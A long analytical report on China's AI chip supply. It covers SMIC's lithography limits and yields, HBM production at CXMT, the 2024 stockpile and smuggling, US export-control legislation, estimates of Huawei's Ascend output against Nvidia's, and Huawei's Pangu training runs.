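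Each extra exposure occupies the lithography machine again and requires its own coating, etching, cleaning and measurement. A layer with three exposures takes about three times as much machine time as a layer with one, so the same machines finish fewer wafers. Extra exposures also require more masks (the plates that carry the pattern) and more equipment for the other steps, which makes each wafer more expensive.

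Extra passes also cause defects. The patterns have to line up to within a few nanometres, and a small shift can join two wires or cut one. Losses also multiply from pass to pass. If each pass ruined just 0.5% of the dies, 40 extra passes would ruin about 18%. (These figures are only an example.)

SMIC's production is slow. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to packaged chip, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. Multipatterning is probably only part of the reason, since TSMC also printed its first 7 nm-class chips with DUV. The delay means the Ascends finished in 2026 came from wafers SMIC started between about May 2025 and April 2026, when it had less capacity than it does now. The delay also slows improvement, because engineers wait longer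 to see how a change affects finished chips.

### SMIC's densest process

SMIC makes the Ascend 950 on N+3, its most advanced process in mass production. Epoch AI puts N+3's density at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC makes Nvidia's Rubin on N3P, which is nearly twice as dense, at about 224 million.

Sources disagree on what to call N+3. Tom's Hardware and Lee's *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (2026) describe it as 7 nm-class, while Yeni Akit's *SMIC, fason çip üretiminde TSMC ve Samsung’un ardından üçüncü sırada* calls it 5 nm-class. Epoch AI calls it a 7 nm node in one passage but compares its density to that of a 5–6 nm process in another. The density figure is a better guide than any of these labels, although it doesn't measure power use. Lee reports that a teardown of the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor made on N+3, found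 that density had improved further but that the chip was significantly less efficient than foreign chips.

It is unclear how much further SMIC can go with DUV. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* quotes David Dai of the broker Bernstein as saying that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with their current tools. Epoch AI is slightly more optimistic. It expects two more generations within five years, N+4 and N+5, the first about 20% denser than N+3, but it also expects TSMC to keep its lead of about two to one throughout. The difference between these views matters little in practice, since even a 20% gain would leave SMIC far below TSMC's current density.

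### How die size affects yield

Low density hurts twice, because a designer who wants more transistors must use more silicon, and yield falls exponentially with die area. For an average of D defects per square centimetre and a die of area A,

yield = e^(−D × A)

If 70% of 137 mm² phone dies work, as in the earlier example, D is −ln(0.7) ÷ 1.37, or about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The table applies that value to larger dies on a standard 300-millimetre wafer, allowing for partial dies at the edge.

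| Die area | Typical use | Yield | Dies per wafer | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² | phone processor | 70% | ~460 | ~320 |
| 400 mm² | Ascend 950 | 35% | ~143 | ~50 |
| 665 mm² | Ascend 910C | 18% | ~80 | ~14 |
| 800 mm² | close to the largest printable die | 12% | ~65 | ~8 |

Because the 70% is an assumption, the table illustrates how yield depends on area and doesn't measure SMIC's yield. The formula also somewhat understates the share of usable dies. Defects tend to cluster, which leaves more large dies intact than a random scatter would, and a chipmaker can often switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest as a slower product.

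The published yields for SMIC are in the same range. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg figure of about 20% for the largest dies from Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip designer that uses SMIC's older N+2 process. Hindustan Times reports that industry insiders put the yield of advanced chips made with DUV at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%. On the curve above, a 20% yield corresponds to a die of about 620 mm² and a 40% yield to one of about 350 mm². Neither source gives a die size, so these figures can't confirm the curve.

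Because N+3 is less dense than N3P, a design that takes up 400 mm² on N3P would need about 800 mm² on N+3. Even if both processes had the same defect density, the larger area would cut the yield from 35% to 12%. In practice, a designer would split the chip into two dies, as Huawei does, and accept more difficult packaging.

If SMIC halved its defect density, the yield of 665 mm² 910C dies would rise from 18% to 42%, more than doubling the number of working dies per wafer. Patel and colleagues regard raising yield as an important way for SMIC to make more Ascends without giving Huawei more wafers, and report that SMIC's best engineers are working on it.

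### How many wafers SMIC can make

Patel and colleagues estimate SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They call this conservative, but later figures suggest it may be high. Tom's Hardware reports a goal of raising 7 nm and 5 nm production fivefold within two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of about 20,000. The same article gives a 2025 range of 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month for all processes at 22 nm or finer, rising to 50,000 to 60,000 or more in 2026. The 2025 range includes older processes as well as 7 nm, yet 45,000 advanced wafers would make up 90% of even its upper end.

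Global Times reports that SMIC's total capacity reached 1.12 million eight-inch-equivalent wafers a month at the end of September 2026, up from 1.02 million a year earlier. That equals about 500,000 of the 12-inch wafers used for advanced chips, so 60,000 a month would be about 12% of the company's capacity.

Huawei needs relatively few of these wafers. Epoch AI estimates that it will produce about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, which takes 2.14 million working dies. At 50 working dies per wafer, SMIC would have to start about 3,500 wafers a month. At a yield of 20%, it would have to start about 6,200. These wafer starts would use 6% to 10% of the capacity Patel and colleagues estimate for 2026, or 18% to 31% if capacity were only 20,000 wafers a month. Packaging losses would raise these shares somewhat.

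### Whether logic dies still limit output

Patel and colleagues concluded in September 2025 that memory would replace SMIC as the bottleneck for Ascends by the end of that year. They calculate that 20,000 wafers a month or fewer would give Huawei millions of dies. They give the die count "per month", but 20,000 wafers have room for only about 1.6 million 910C dies, so the count makes sense only per year. With unlimited memory, they think, Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. At the yield in the example, that would take almost 59,000 wafers a month, practically all the advanced capacity they attribute to SMIC. Huawei could therefore make 5 million only if nobody else got any wafers, and it could not plan on that.

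Several reports from 2026 still describe a shortage at SMIC. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes the foundry's capacity as a more immediate constraint than design capability, but that comparison leaves out memory. In September, Huawei dropped plans for a full international launch of its new AI chips because it could not meet demand at home. The Russian-language report *Huawei не способна удовлетворить спрос даже внутри Китая* (2026) attributes the shortfall to SMIC. But a lack of memory would also leave Huawei with too few finished chips, so the shortfall alone doesn't show which part is scarce.

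SMIC's high utilisation rates are weak evidence of how hard it is to get an N+3 wafer, because they cover the whole company, which mostly makes older kinds of chip. The rate was 93.7% in the second quarter of 2026 (James 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*) and 97.3% in the third (The Standard, *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*). SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, attributed the strong third quarter to demand for power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers (Global Times, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). Such chips go into AI servers but don't need a 7 nm process.

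The best evidence that the supply of logic dies still matters may be the Ascend 950PR, which uses a cheaper memory that CXMT makes in quantity. Tom's Hardware reports a target of about 750,000 units for 2026 and expects that to fall short of demand. If memory isn't limiting the 950PR, the most likely limits are logic dies, packaging and the eight-month production cycle. But memory prices have risen worldwide, so a shortage of the cheaper kind is also possible.

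In 2026, the tighter limit was probably memory for Ascends that need HBM, and SMIC's production for the 950PR and for smaller designers without Huawei's priority. Logic could matter more as Chinese memory production grows. Every 1,000 wafers a month supports about 300,000 Ascend 950s a year at the example's yield, so Huawei could triple its output without using an implausible share of SMIC's capacity, but only if it can get the wafers. Zhao expects a severe capacity shortage from 2027 until the middle or second half of 2028. After that, he thinks the supply of AI-related memory may roughly match demand while computing chips stay scarce.

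### Other customers for the same wafers

Huawei competes for wafers with other Chinese designers, some of which are also its customers. Cambricon is the largest of the specialist rivals. Tom's Hardware reports that Cambricon aims to deliver 500,000 accelerators in 2026, including up to 300,000 of its best models. That would be more than three times its 2025 output. ByteDance accounts for more than half of Cambricon's orders. Hygon, MetaX, Moore Threads and Biren also sell AI chips, and Alibaba and Baidu design their own.

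In *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, Deng (2026) reports the following shares of China's AI server market from the research firm TrendForce. The 2026 figures are forecasts.

| Source of the chips | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chip suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon | 46% | 56% |
| Chinese internet companies' own designs | 20% | 23% |
| Foreign suppliers | 34% | 21% |

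A wafer that goes to Cambricon or Alibaba is lost to Huawei but still adds to China's supply of compute. Competition for wafers among chip designers therefore affects Huawei's share of that supply more than the national total. Estimates that count only Huawei's Ascend chips will miss a meaningful part of what Chinese developers can buy.

Wafers used for phone chips add nothing to AI compute. At the yield in the example, making 10 million phone processors in a year takes about 2,600 wafers a month, three quarters of what Huawei needs for all its 950s in 2026. Patel and colleagues think phone chips have taken priority because small dies are a better business on a process with poor yields. They also argue that Huawei could make fewer phone chips with little harm to China, because Oppo and Xiaomi can still have their phone processors made at TSMC. That may be true for the country, but Huawei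 would lose phone sales, so it seems unlikely to cut production very far unless the government insists.

### Huawei's factories and Chinese lithography

Huawei is trying to reduce its dependence on SMIC. Patel and colleagues estimate that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up 27% from 2023, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. It had bought almost none in 2022. They also describe SiCarrier, a toolmaker that Huawei created to copy foreign machines, and factories that they believe Huawei owns and runs.

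According to reports cited in 2025, these factories together could exceed SMIC's production by 2026. In 2026, Tom's Hardware was still writing that two plants could exceed SMIC's comparable lines "once fully operational", and that their ownership was unclear. So the extra capacity seems to be arriving later than the reports suggested. New factories would also need lithography machines from the same limited stock, and their engineers would have to learn much of what SMIC's engineers already know.

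China's own lithography machines are further behind. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), the leading Chinese maker, showed a model of its next "dry" machine in November 2026. A dry machine has air rather than water below the lens and can't print lines as fine as SMIC's immersion machines can. SMEE claims that several of its machines have processed more than 10 million wafers in total on Chinese production lines, according to Global Times. That experience is useful mostly for older kinds of chip. SMEE also has an immersion machine, but nobody has confirmed that it is used in production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

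EUV is another large step beyond immersion. It needs a different light source, mirrors in place of lenses, and a vacuum, because air and glass absorb the light. Epoch AI expects China's effort to build advanced lithography machines to produce results only after 2030. Even Xiang Ligang, a Chinese industry analyst who is generally upbeat about the country's chipmakers, told Global Times that the most advanced lithography machines remain a bottleneck. For the rest of this decade, SMIC's output of AI chips will probably depend on DUV machines from ASML.

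### The MATCH Act

Chinese factories have been able to buy many DUV machines because allied controls are looser than American ones. Patel and colleagues write that Japan and the Netherlands have often followed new US rules six months late or not at all, which gave Chinese buyers time to place rush orders. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, though it has since fallen. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that Chinese factories own at least 340 DUV machines, more than double the number at the end of 2023, though only some of these machines make advanced chips.

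ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that American toolmakers are not allowed to service equipment in advanced Chinese factories, while ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron are.

Members of both US parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026 to close these gaps. As Tom's Hardware described it that spring, the bill would

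- ban exports of immersion DUV machines to any buyer in China;
- restrict SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei by name, along with all their factories and affiliates, and apply a presumption of denial to tools, spare parts and servicing;
- give allied governments 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, after which the United States would apply its own to their companies.

The deadline could move by up to 90 days, according to Zhang (2026) in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*. The bill would put the controls into statute, so a later administration could not relax them without Congress.

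Congress had not passed the bill as of early December 2026, but Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had cleared it for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Negotiators had softened the servicing provision so that ASML would need US permission to maintain restricted machines instead of facing an outright ban, and the benefit to ASML depends on how often officials grant that permission.

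The Dutch government and the European Commission oppose the bill. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, argues that it would speed up China's development of competing tools. Hindustan Times makes the same argument and notes that Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market has already grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter. It adds that the bill would also do harm outside AI, because China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which are used in cars and household electronics, and would need DUV machines to make more.

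The ban on new machines would probably have little effect on current Ascend production, because it uses few wafers and China already owns many machines. The ban would matter more for the plan to reach 100,000 advanced wafers a month. Limits on servicing could hurt existing production, because multipatterning depends on precise alignment and badly maintained machines lose precision. A pseudonymous lithography specialist cited by Hindustan Times warns that if servicing were limited, a Chinese company might take over the machines, hire ASML's local staff and learn from both.

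If the bill became law at the end of 2026, the deadline for allies would fall around the end of May 2027, or late August with the extension. With an eight-month production cycle, the first Ascends that SMIC made entirely under the new limits would reach customers in early 2028 at the earliest.

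## High-bandwidth memory: CXMT, the foreign stockpile and Huawei's output

Huawei can get HBM for its Ascend chips from Chinese factories, from a stock of mostly Samsung memory that Chinese firms built up in 2024, or from smugglers. Chinese production has barely begun, the stock is probably almost used up, and outsiders can only guess how much is smuggled. Estimates of Huawei's output depend heavily on what analysts assume about each source.

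### How HBM is made

To make a stack of HBM, manufacturers

1. print DRAM dies on a wafer, leaving room in each die for vertical connections;
2. etch thousands of narrow holes into the silicon and fill them with copper, which will carry signals between layers (these are through-silicon vias, or TSVs);
3. glue the wafer to a carrier and grind its back until the silicon is only tens of micrometres thick;
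4. test the dies, cut the wafer up and discard the dies that failed;
5. stack eight or more good dies on a base die, which handles traffic to the processor, and bond each layer to the one below, usually with tiny bumps of solder.

HBM dies need vertical connections and stacking, which ordinary DRAM does not, and they must be ground thinner. They are also larger, so a greater share of them contain defects. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026), an analysis from SemiAnalysis, estimates that an ordinary DRAM wafer yields more than three times as many bits as an HBM wafer.

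Each added layer is another chance to lose the whole stack. Thin dies crack and warp, heat strains them, and one bad joint can ruin the good dies above and below it. If each layer bonds successfully with probability p, a stack of n layers works with probability

stack yield = pⁿ

Wang and colleagues estimate that 35% of the HBM dies from CXMT, China's largest memory maker, pass their tests, and that 70% of its eight-layer stacks then survive assembly. The overall yield is therefore about 25%, so CXMT has to make about 33 dies for every eight-layer stack it can sell. If all the assembly losses came from bonding layers, each layer would have a 95.6% chance of bonding successfully. At that rate, only 59% of twelve-layer stacks would survive assembly, and the overall yield would fall to about 20%. The real yield would probably be lower, because taller stacks are harder to cool and to keep flat.

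### How far CXMT trails the leaders

CXMT is already a large maker of ordinary DRAM. Wang and colleagues expect it to reach 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, compared with 385,000 for Micron, 595,000 for SK Hynix and 720,000 for Samsung. They estimate that only about 5,000 of CXMT's 265,000 monthly wafers went to HBM at the end of 2025, and expect about 30,000 at the end of 2026.

One reason for the small share is that CXMT makes less profit on each wafer it moves from ordinary memory to HBM. DRAM prices have risen so far that the company had an operating margin of about 70% in the first quarter of 2026, almost entirely on ordinary memory. The prospectus for its July share sale didn't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues expect the Chinese government to push CXMT towards HBM anyway, because the country's AI chips depend on it.

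The other reason is that CXMT hasn't mastered making HBM. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues thought it was still struggling to supply eight-layer HBM3 reliably and might skip to the next generation, HBM3E. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported at the end of August that CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* suggests mass production could follow in 2027. According to Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs*, Cambricon and Alibaba's chip division are testing the memory for products due in 2027.

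A less encouraging Reuters report in late October, carried in The Standard as *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, put CXMT's HBM3E yield at 20% to 30%, against about 70% at SK Hynix. If those figures cover the whole process, SK Hynix makes 11 or 12 dies for each working eight-layer stack and CXMT makes 27 to 40. One of Reuters' sources said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3. SK Hynix and Samsung started selling HBM3E in 2024 and have since moved on to HBM4. People familiar with CXMT put it three to five years behind the two Korean companies, according to Asianet Newsable.

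US controls have slowed CXMT but haven't cut it off from equipment. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that CXMT could still buy TSV tools from Japanese suppliers. The company had also stockpiled years' worth of equipment in 2024, when it expected a US blacklisting that didn't come. Chinese packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu are building their own lines for TSVs and stacking, so controls on CXMT alone would miss part of the process.

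### The stockpile of 2024

Buyers had expected the December 2024 HBM control for months. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent 11.4 million stacks to China before the compliance deadline at the end of that month, including 7 million after the announcement. Their total, which includes other suppliers and routes, is 13 million. Epoch AI's main text gives "more than 10 million", but its calculation also starts from 13 million. The 11 and 13 million figures therefore differ mostly because they cover different suppliers and routes.

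A typical stack from the stockpile holds 16 gigabytes, and an Ascend 910C needs 128, so each chip takes eight stacks. If none are lost in packaging, two million stacks are enough for 250,000 chips, and 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million chips.

Epoch AI estimates how many were left at the start of 2026 by assuming that 80% of the stacks went to Huawei and that 80% of packages work:

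| | Million stacks |
|---|---|
| Foreign stacks in China | 13.0 |
| Huawei's share | 10.4 |
| Used for about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, with packaging losses | 7.6 |
| Left for 2026 | 2.8 |

After further packaging losses, 2.8 million stacks make about 280,000 910Cs. This estimate is sensitive to the assumptions because it depends on a small difference between two large numbers. If Huawei got 70% of the stacks, its remaining stock would make 150,000 chips, compared with 410,000 if it got 90%.

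Huawei's output in 2025 is uncertain too. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025) relays a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. This implies about 300,000 in 2025, less than half the 653,000 that Patel and colleagues forecast. If Epoch AI's calculation used 300,000, the stockpile would have enough memory left for about 590,000 more 910Cs in 2026, close to Huawei's reported plan. The stockpile supports the same two-year total either way, so a lower figure for 2025 would mean more production in 2026.

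Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026, while Patel and colleagues expected it to run out by the end of 2025. Huawei has little reason to save it. The stacks are mostly HBM2E, an older generation, and are too small and slow for the Ascend 950DT, which has room for only four stacks. The 910C can use them, and customers are already waiting for more chips than Huawei can deliver.

### Smuggled memory

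The December 2024 rule exempts memory already packaged with a processor, so a trader can attach HBM to a cheap processor that is legal to export. The buyer can then remove the memory and put it on an Ascend. Patel and colleagues say that two distributors of Samsung memory, CoAsia and Faraday, supplied HBM this way, on non-functional chips. They believe this trade stopped in 2025 after they exposed it, but they don't believe all smuggling stopped. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues wrote that Chinese companies were still getting HBM3 through foreign offices, partner companies and packaging firms in third countries.

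Epoch AI estimates the quantity indirectly. It takes the two distributors' published monthly revenue, treats anything above a baseline as smuggled HBM, and converts that excess to gigabytes at $15 each. It then assigns 80% of the memory to Huawei. Epoch AI calls the result highly speculative.

The assumed price is particularly weak. The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026), another Reuters report, says that grey-market HBM typically costs several times what buyers outside China pay. If the distributors charged $45 per gigabyte, they sold only a third as much memory for the same revenue. But they may have charged less than the final buyers paid, and the two companies' accounts don't include sales by other smugglers.

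Epoch AI assumes that Huawei used the HBM smuggled in 2025 to make 910Cs that year. This leaves enough of the stockpile to make another 150,000 in 2026 and raises that year's total from 280,000 to 430,000. The smuggling estimate for 2026 adds 80,000 950DTs. Altogether, 230,000 of Huawei's estimated 2026 chips depend on the smuggling figures.

### Huawei's output in 2026

The unit counts below are Epoch AI's median estimates. The H100e figures use the peak-speed ratios given earlier, 0.79 for the 910C and 0.505 for both versions of the 950.

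| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | cheaper non-HBM memory | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C | stockpile, stretched by 2025 smuggling | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, with as much compute as 23 million H100s. Huawei would therefore produce a quarter as many chips but less than 4% as much compute. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's compute reaches only 6% of Nvidia's. Huawei does slightly better on memory bandwidth, where its chips would match about 1.15 million H100s, or between 5% and 6% of Nvidia's total.

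The total of 1.5 million units matches the number Huawei expects to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. This supports the estimate somewhat, but Huawei's expectation isn't a count of finished chips, and the largest line in the table is also a reported Huawei target.

The estimate for domestic HBM is less certain. Epoch AI takes SemiAnalysis's figures for the wafers that CXMT uses for HBM and assumes that Huawei gets 75% of the output. It adds another 10% from XMC, a smaller Chinese memory maker, all of which it assigns to Huawei. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches the 2026 figure of 30,000 wafers a month only at the end of the year, and allows five months from starting a wafer to finishing an Ascend. Chips completed in 2026 therefore use HBM from wafers started between about August 2025 and July 2026, when CXMT averaged perhaps 9,000 a month.

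These two timing assumptions cut the estimate by a factor of four. Without them, domestic HBM would support about 960,000 950DTs, and Huawei's total would rise to about 1.24 million H100e, or 5.4% of Nvidia's output. Both assumptions seem reasonable, because a factory can't ship a year's worth of memory from capacity it adds in December.

More recent evidence suggests that 240,000 may even be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei hadn't named the maker of its own HBM. The first 950DT cluster started work that month. A news report reposted on SemiWiki, a semiconductor forum, gives Huawei's goal as about 100,000 950DTs, less than a third of Epoch AI's combined 320,000. A forum repost is weak evidence, but if it is right, the total falls to about 770,000 H100e. Huawei's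 output would drop only from 3.8% to 3.3% of Nvidia's, since the 950DT is a small part of the total.

### Why other estimates are lower

*AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), Senate testimony that argues for tighter controls, cites a lower estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The institute put Huawei's 2026 output at 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, about 1% to 2% of its 6.89 million estimate for the US. At 3.4 H100e per B300, that is about 210,000 to 545,000 H100e for Huawei and 23.5 million for the US. The US figure is very close to Epoch AI's 23 million for Nvidia, so the two organisations differ over Huawei's output rather than American output.

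The 950PR could account for most of the disagreement. Without it, Epoch AI's total would be about 500,000 H100e, inside the Institute for Progress range. The institute published its estimate in October 2025, before the 950PR went on sale. The low end of its range equals about 270,000 910Cs, the number expected if Huawei had only Chinese HBM and made only 910Cs.

Patel and colleagues made that assumption in September 2025. They forecast that CXMT would produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and that Huawei's output would fall sharply from its 2025 level. They left out smuggling and assumed the foreign stockpile would be gone. They also judged slower memory unsuitable for running leading models at scale or training them with reinforcement learning. Xu announced the 950PR later that month.

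Their forecast for Chinese HBM may have been too high. Each 950DT takes four stacks instead of eight, so Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 domestic 950DTs requires only 960,000 stacks, or 1.2 million if 80% of packages work. Huawei seems to have avoided the predicted collapse mainly because it sold a chip that doesn't need HBM and still had foreign memory to use.

McGuire considered a scenario in which Huawei does very well, making 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, and concluded that it would still fall far short of Nvidia. He described the 2025 figure as double the highest public estimate, but Patel and colleagues had already forecast 805,000, and Epoch AI also estimates 800,000. His 2025 figure therefore now looks realistic, though his 2026 figure is a third above Epoch AI's median.

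### What the shortage does to prices

Ascend prices rose during 2026. The Standard reports that a 950PR sold for about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year and more than 80,000 in September, while a 910C board went from about 90,000 yuan to more than 110,000. Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan for the 950DT, 20% to 50% above its quotes of two months earlier. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) converts the 250,000 yuan to $37,255.

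Customers pay about three times as much for the 950DT as for the 950PR, which has the same logic dies but cheaper memory. Part of the difference comes from packaging costs and from Huawei's ability to charge more for a chip that customers can't replace, but the size of the premium suggests that HBM is much scarcer than logic dies. The rise in the 950PR's price suggests that ordinary memory is getting expensive too.

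At this price, rather than the $20,000 Epoch AI assumes, buying enough 950DTs to match the memory bandwidth of a $40,000 B300 costs about $75,000, and matching its peak arithmetic costs about $250,000. The actual cost gap depends on what a Chinese buyer would have to pay for a B300, which isn't legally on sale in China.

### The ramp to 2028 and 2030

Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to raise its HBM production to 55,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. CXMT would still make only 12% of the world's HBM wafers. Epoch AI combines these figures with assumptions that yields improve and that Huawei's share of CXMT's output gradually falls to 65% as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. Under these assumptions, Huawei's output using domestic HBM alone would grow from about 120,000 H100e in 2026 to just under 1 million in 2028, compared with nearly 100 million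 for Nvidia.

Epoch AI splits Nvidia's lead over this domestic output into the amount of usable HBM and what each company gets out of a gigabyte:

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total compute | ~200× | ~100× |
| Bandwidth per gigabyte of HBM | 0.96× | 2.9× |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71× | 32× |

Huawei makes up most of its disadvantage in memory supply by 2028, but its total compute only doubles relative to Nvidia's because Nvidia's chips improve faster. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's main product that year, Rubin Ultra, will deliver 38 PFLOPS at 4 bits with 256 gigabytes of HBM. Huawei's Ascend 960DT will deliver 4 PFLOPS with 288 gigabytes. Each gigabyte of HBM therefore supports about ten times as much arithmetic on Nvidia's chip. The 960DT also uses more memory per unit of arithmetic than its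 predecessor, the 96-gigabyte 950DT, because it has three times the memory but only twice the arithmetic performance.

The Nvidia side of this comparison is uncertain because reports of Rubin Ultra's memory range from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte. Nvidia could build far fewer chips from the same supply with the larger figure. Epoch AI says the compute gap stays above 20 times even at the extremes of its confidence intervals.

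The 970, due in 2028 according to Huawei's September 2026 roadmap, could narrow the gap somewhat. It has the same 288 gigabytes of memory as the 960DT but 3.5 times its 4-bit speed. If Huawei put all of its domestic HBM for 2028 into 970s, its output would rise to about 3.5 million H100e by the 4-bit score, or 3.5% of Nvidia's. The gain for training would be smaller, because the 970 is only 1.8 times as fast as the 960DT at 8 bits.

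A much faster expansion of Chinese memory production would help more. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, Chinese factories start 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. HBM capacity would then be 18 times what Epoch AI expects at the end of 2026, and total DRAM production would be well above an outside estimate of 1.4 million wafers a month. Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. That is 12% to 18% of what Nvidia should make in 2028, and Nvidia will have had two more years to grow by 2030. Epoch AI assumed that Huawei's Ascend 980 would reach 16 PFLOPS at 4 bits, but Huawei has since announced 28. Based on 4-bit speed, this raises the range to 21 to 32 million H100e, though the chip's announced 8-bit speed is slightly lower than Epoch AI's assumption implied.

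Smuggling could not plausibly do the same. Epoch AI calculates that smuggling in ten times Huawei's domestic HBM supply in 2028 would cost more than $40 billion, even at $15 per gigabyte, and would lift Huawei to about 11% of Nvidia's output. Demand elsewhere also makes such quantities harder to find. Wang and colleagues expect a worldwide DRAM shortage that could last through 2028, and think it makes the leading suppliers less willing to risk breaking the controls.

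Wider use of ordinary memory is more realistic, since Huawei already uses it in the 950PR. Epoch AI wrote that Huawei's roadmap showed no plans to continue this, but the September version includes a 960PR with a quarter of the 960DT's memory bandwidth. Huawei hasn't said what memory the 960PR will use, though the low bandwidth suggests something cheaper than HBM. Estimates for 2028 that count only HBM chips would then omit the 960PR.

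If Huawei made 3 million 960PRs in 2028, they would add about 3 million H100e at 8 bits, or 6 million by the 4-bit score, which is several times what domestic HBM supports with the 960DT. If each 960PR needed twice the logic area of a 950, SMIC would have to start about 20,000 wafers a month for them at the 400 mm² yield used earlier. That is a quarter of the advanced capacity that Patel and colleagues forecast for 2027, and Huawei's other chips and its rivals' chips would also need wafers.

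These chips suit prefill, and their slower memory may be tolerable in pretraining, which also processes long texts in parallel. But a Chinese developer with plenty of 960PRs would still need HBM chips for decode and reinforcement learning.

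## Huawei's Pangu models: training on Ascend chips

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, is the hardest test of an accelerator because thousands of chips have to stay synchronized for weeks or months. The best-documented attempts to pretrain models on Ascend chips are Huawei's own. In 2025, its Pangu Team published papers on two large models it had pretrained on these chips.

### The two runs

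*Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a dense model with 135 billion parameters, meaning that every token passes through the whole network. Huawei trained it on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips. Each chip had 64 GB of memory, the same amount as the older 910B. The run took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. At the utilisation Huawei reports, this would have taken two and a half to three months.

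The training error of very deep networks often jumps suddenly, which can permanently damage the model. Pangu Ultra has 94 layers, so Huawei rescaled each layer's output according to the network's depth and started from unusually small weights. Huawei reports no jumps at any point in the run. The method would work on any chip, but the result suggests that hardware faults didn't seriously disturb the training.

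The second paper, *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), describes a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, 39 billion of which are active for each token. Huawei trained it on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 1.46 million tokens per second. At that speed, training on 10 trillion tokens would take 79 days.

Huawei compared both models with DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese reasoning model from January 2025:

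| Test | Pangu Ultra | Pangu Ultra MoE | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 80.8 | 81.3 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 74.2 | 75.3 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.5 | 64.3 | 65.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 84.4 | 83.5 | 84.0 |

The three models score almost the same, and the lead on AIME is worth less than one of its 30 questions. But Huawei ran the tests itself, and some results for the version of Pangu Ultra without post-training look odd. That version scores 97% on RACE-High, a reading test on which three rivals get 50% to 57%, but only 61% on DROP, another reading test on which they get 81% to 89%. Differences in the test setup, or similar questions in the training data, seem more likely than a real gap of that size.

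### Training a mixture of experts on 6,000 chips

Developers must choose a model's architecture, such as its number of layers, before training starts, and one that suits Nvidia's chips may suit Ascends badly. Huawei first trained small models of 20 billion parameters. Those with 256 experts learned better than those with 64 or 128, and 512 added little. Huawei then built a simulator that estimates how long an Ascend 910B takes for each calculation, memory access and message, and used it to compare about 10,000 architectures. The one it chose has 61 layers and trains almost 15% faster than an otherwise identical model with 66. In the real run, one training step took 17.2 seconds, compared with the simulator's estimate of 15.5.

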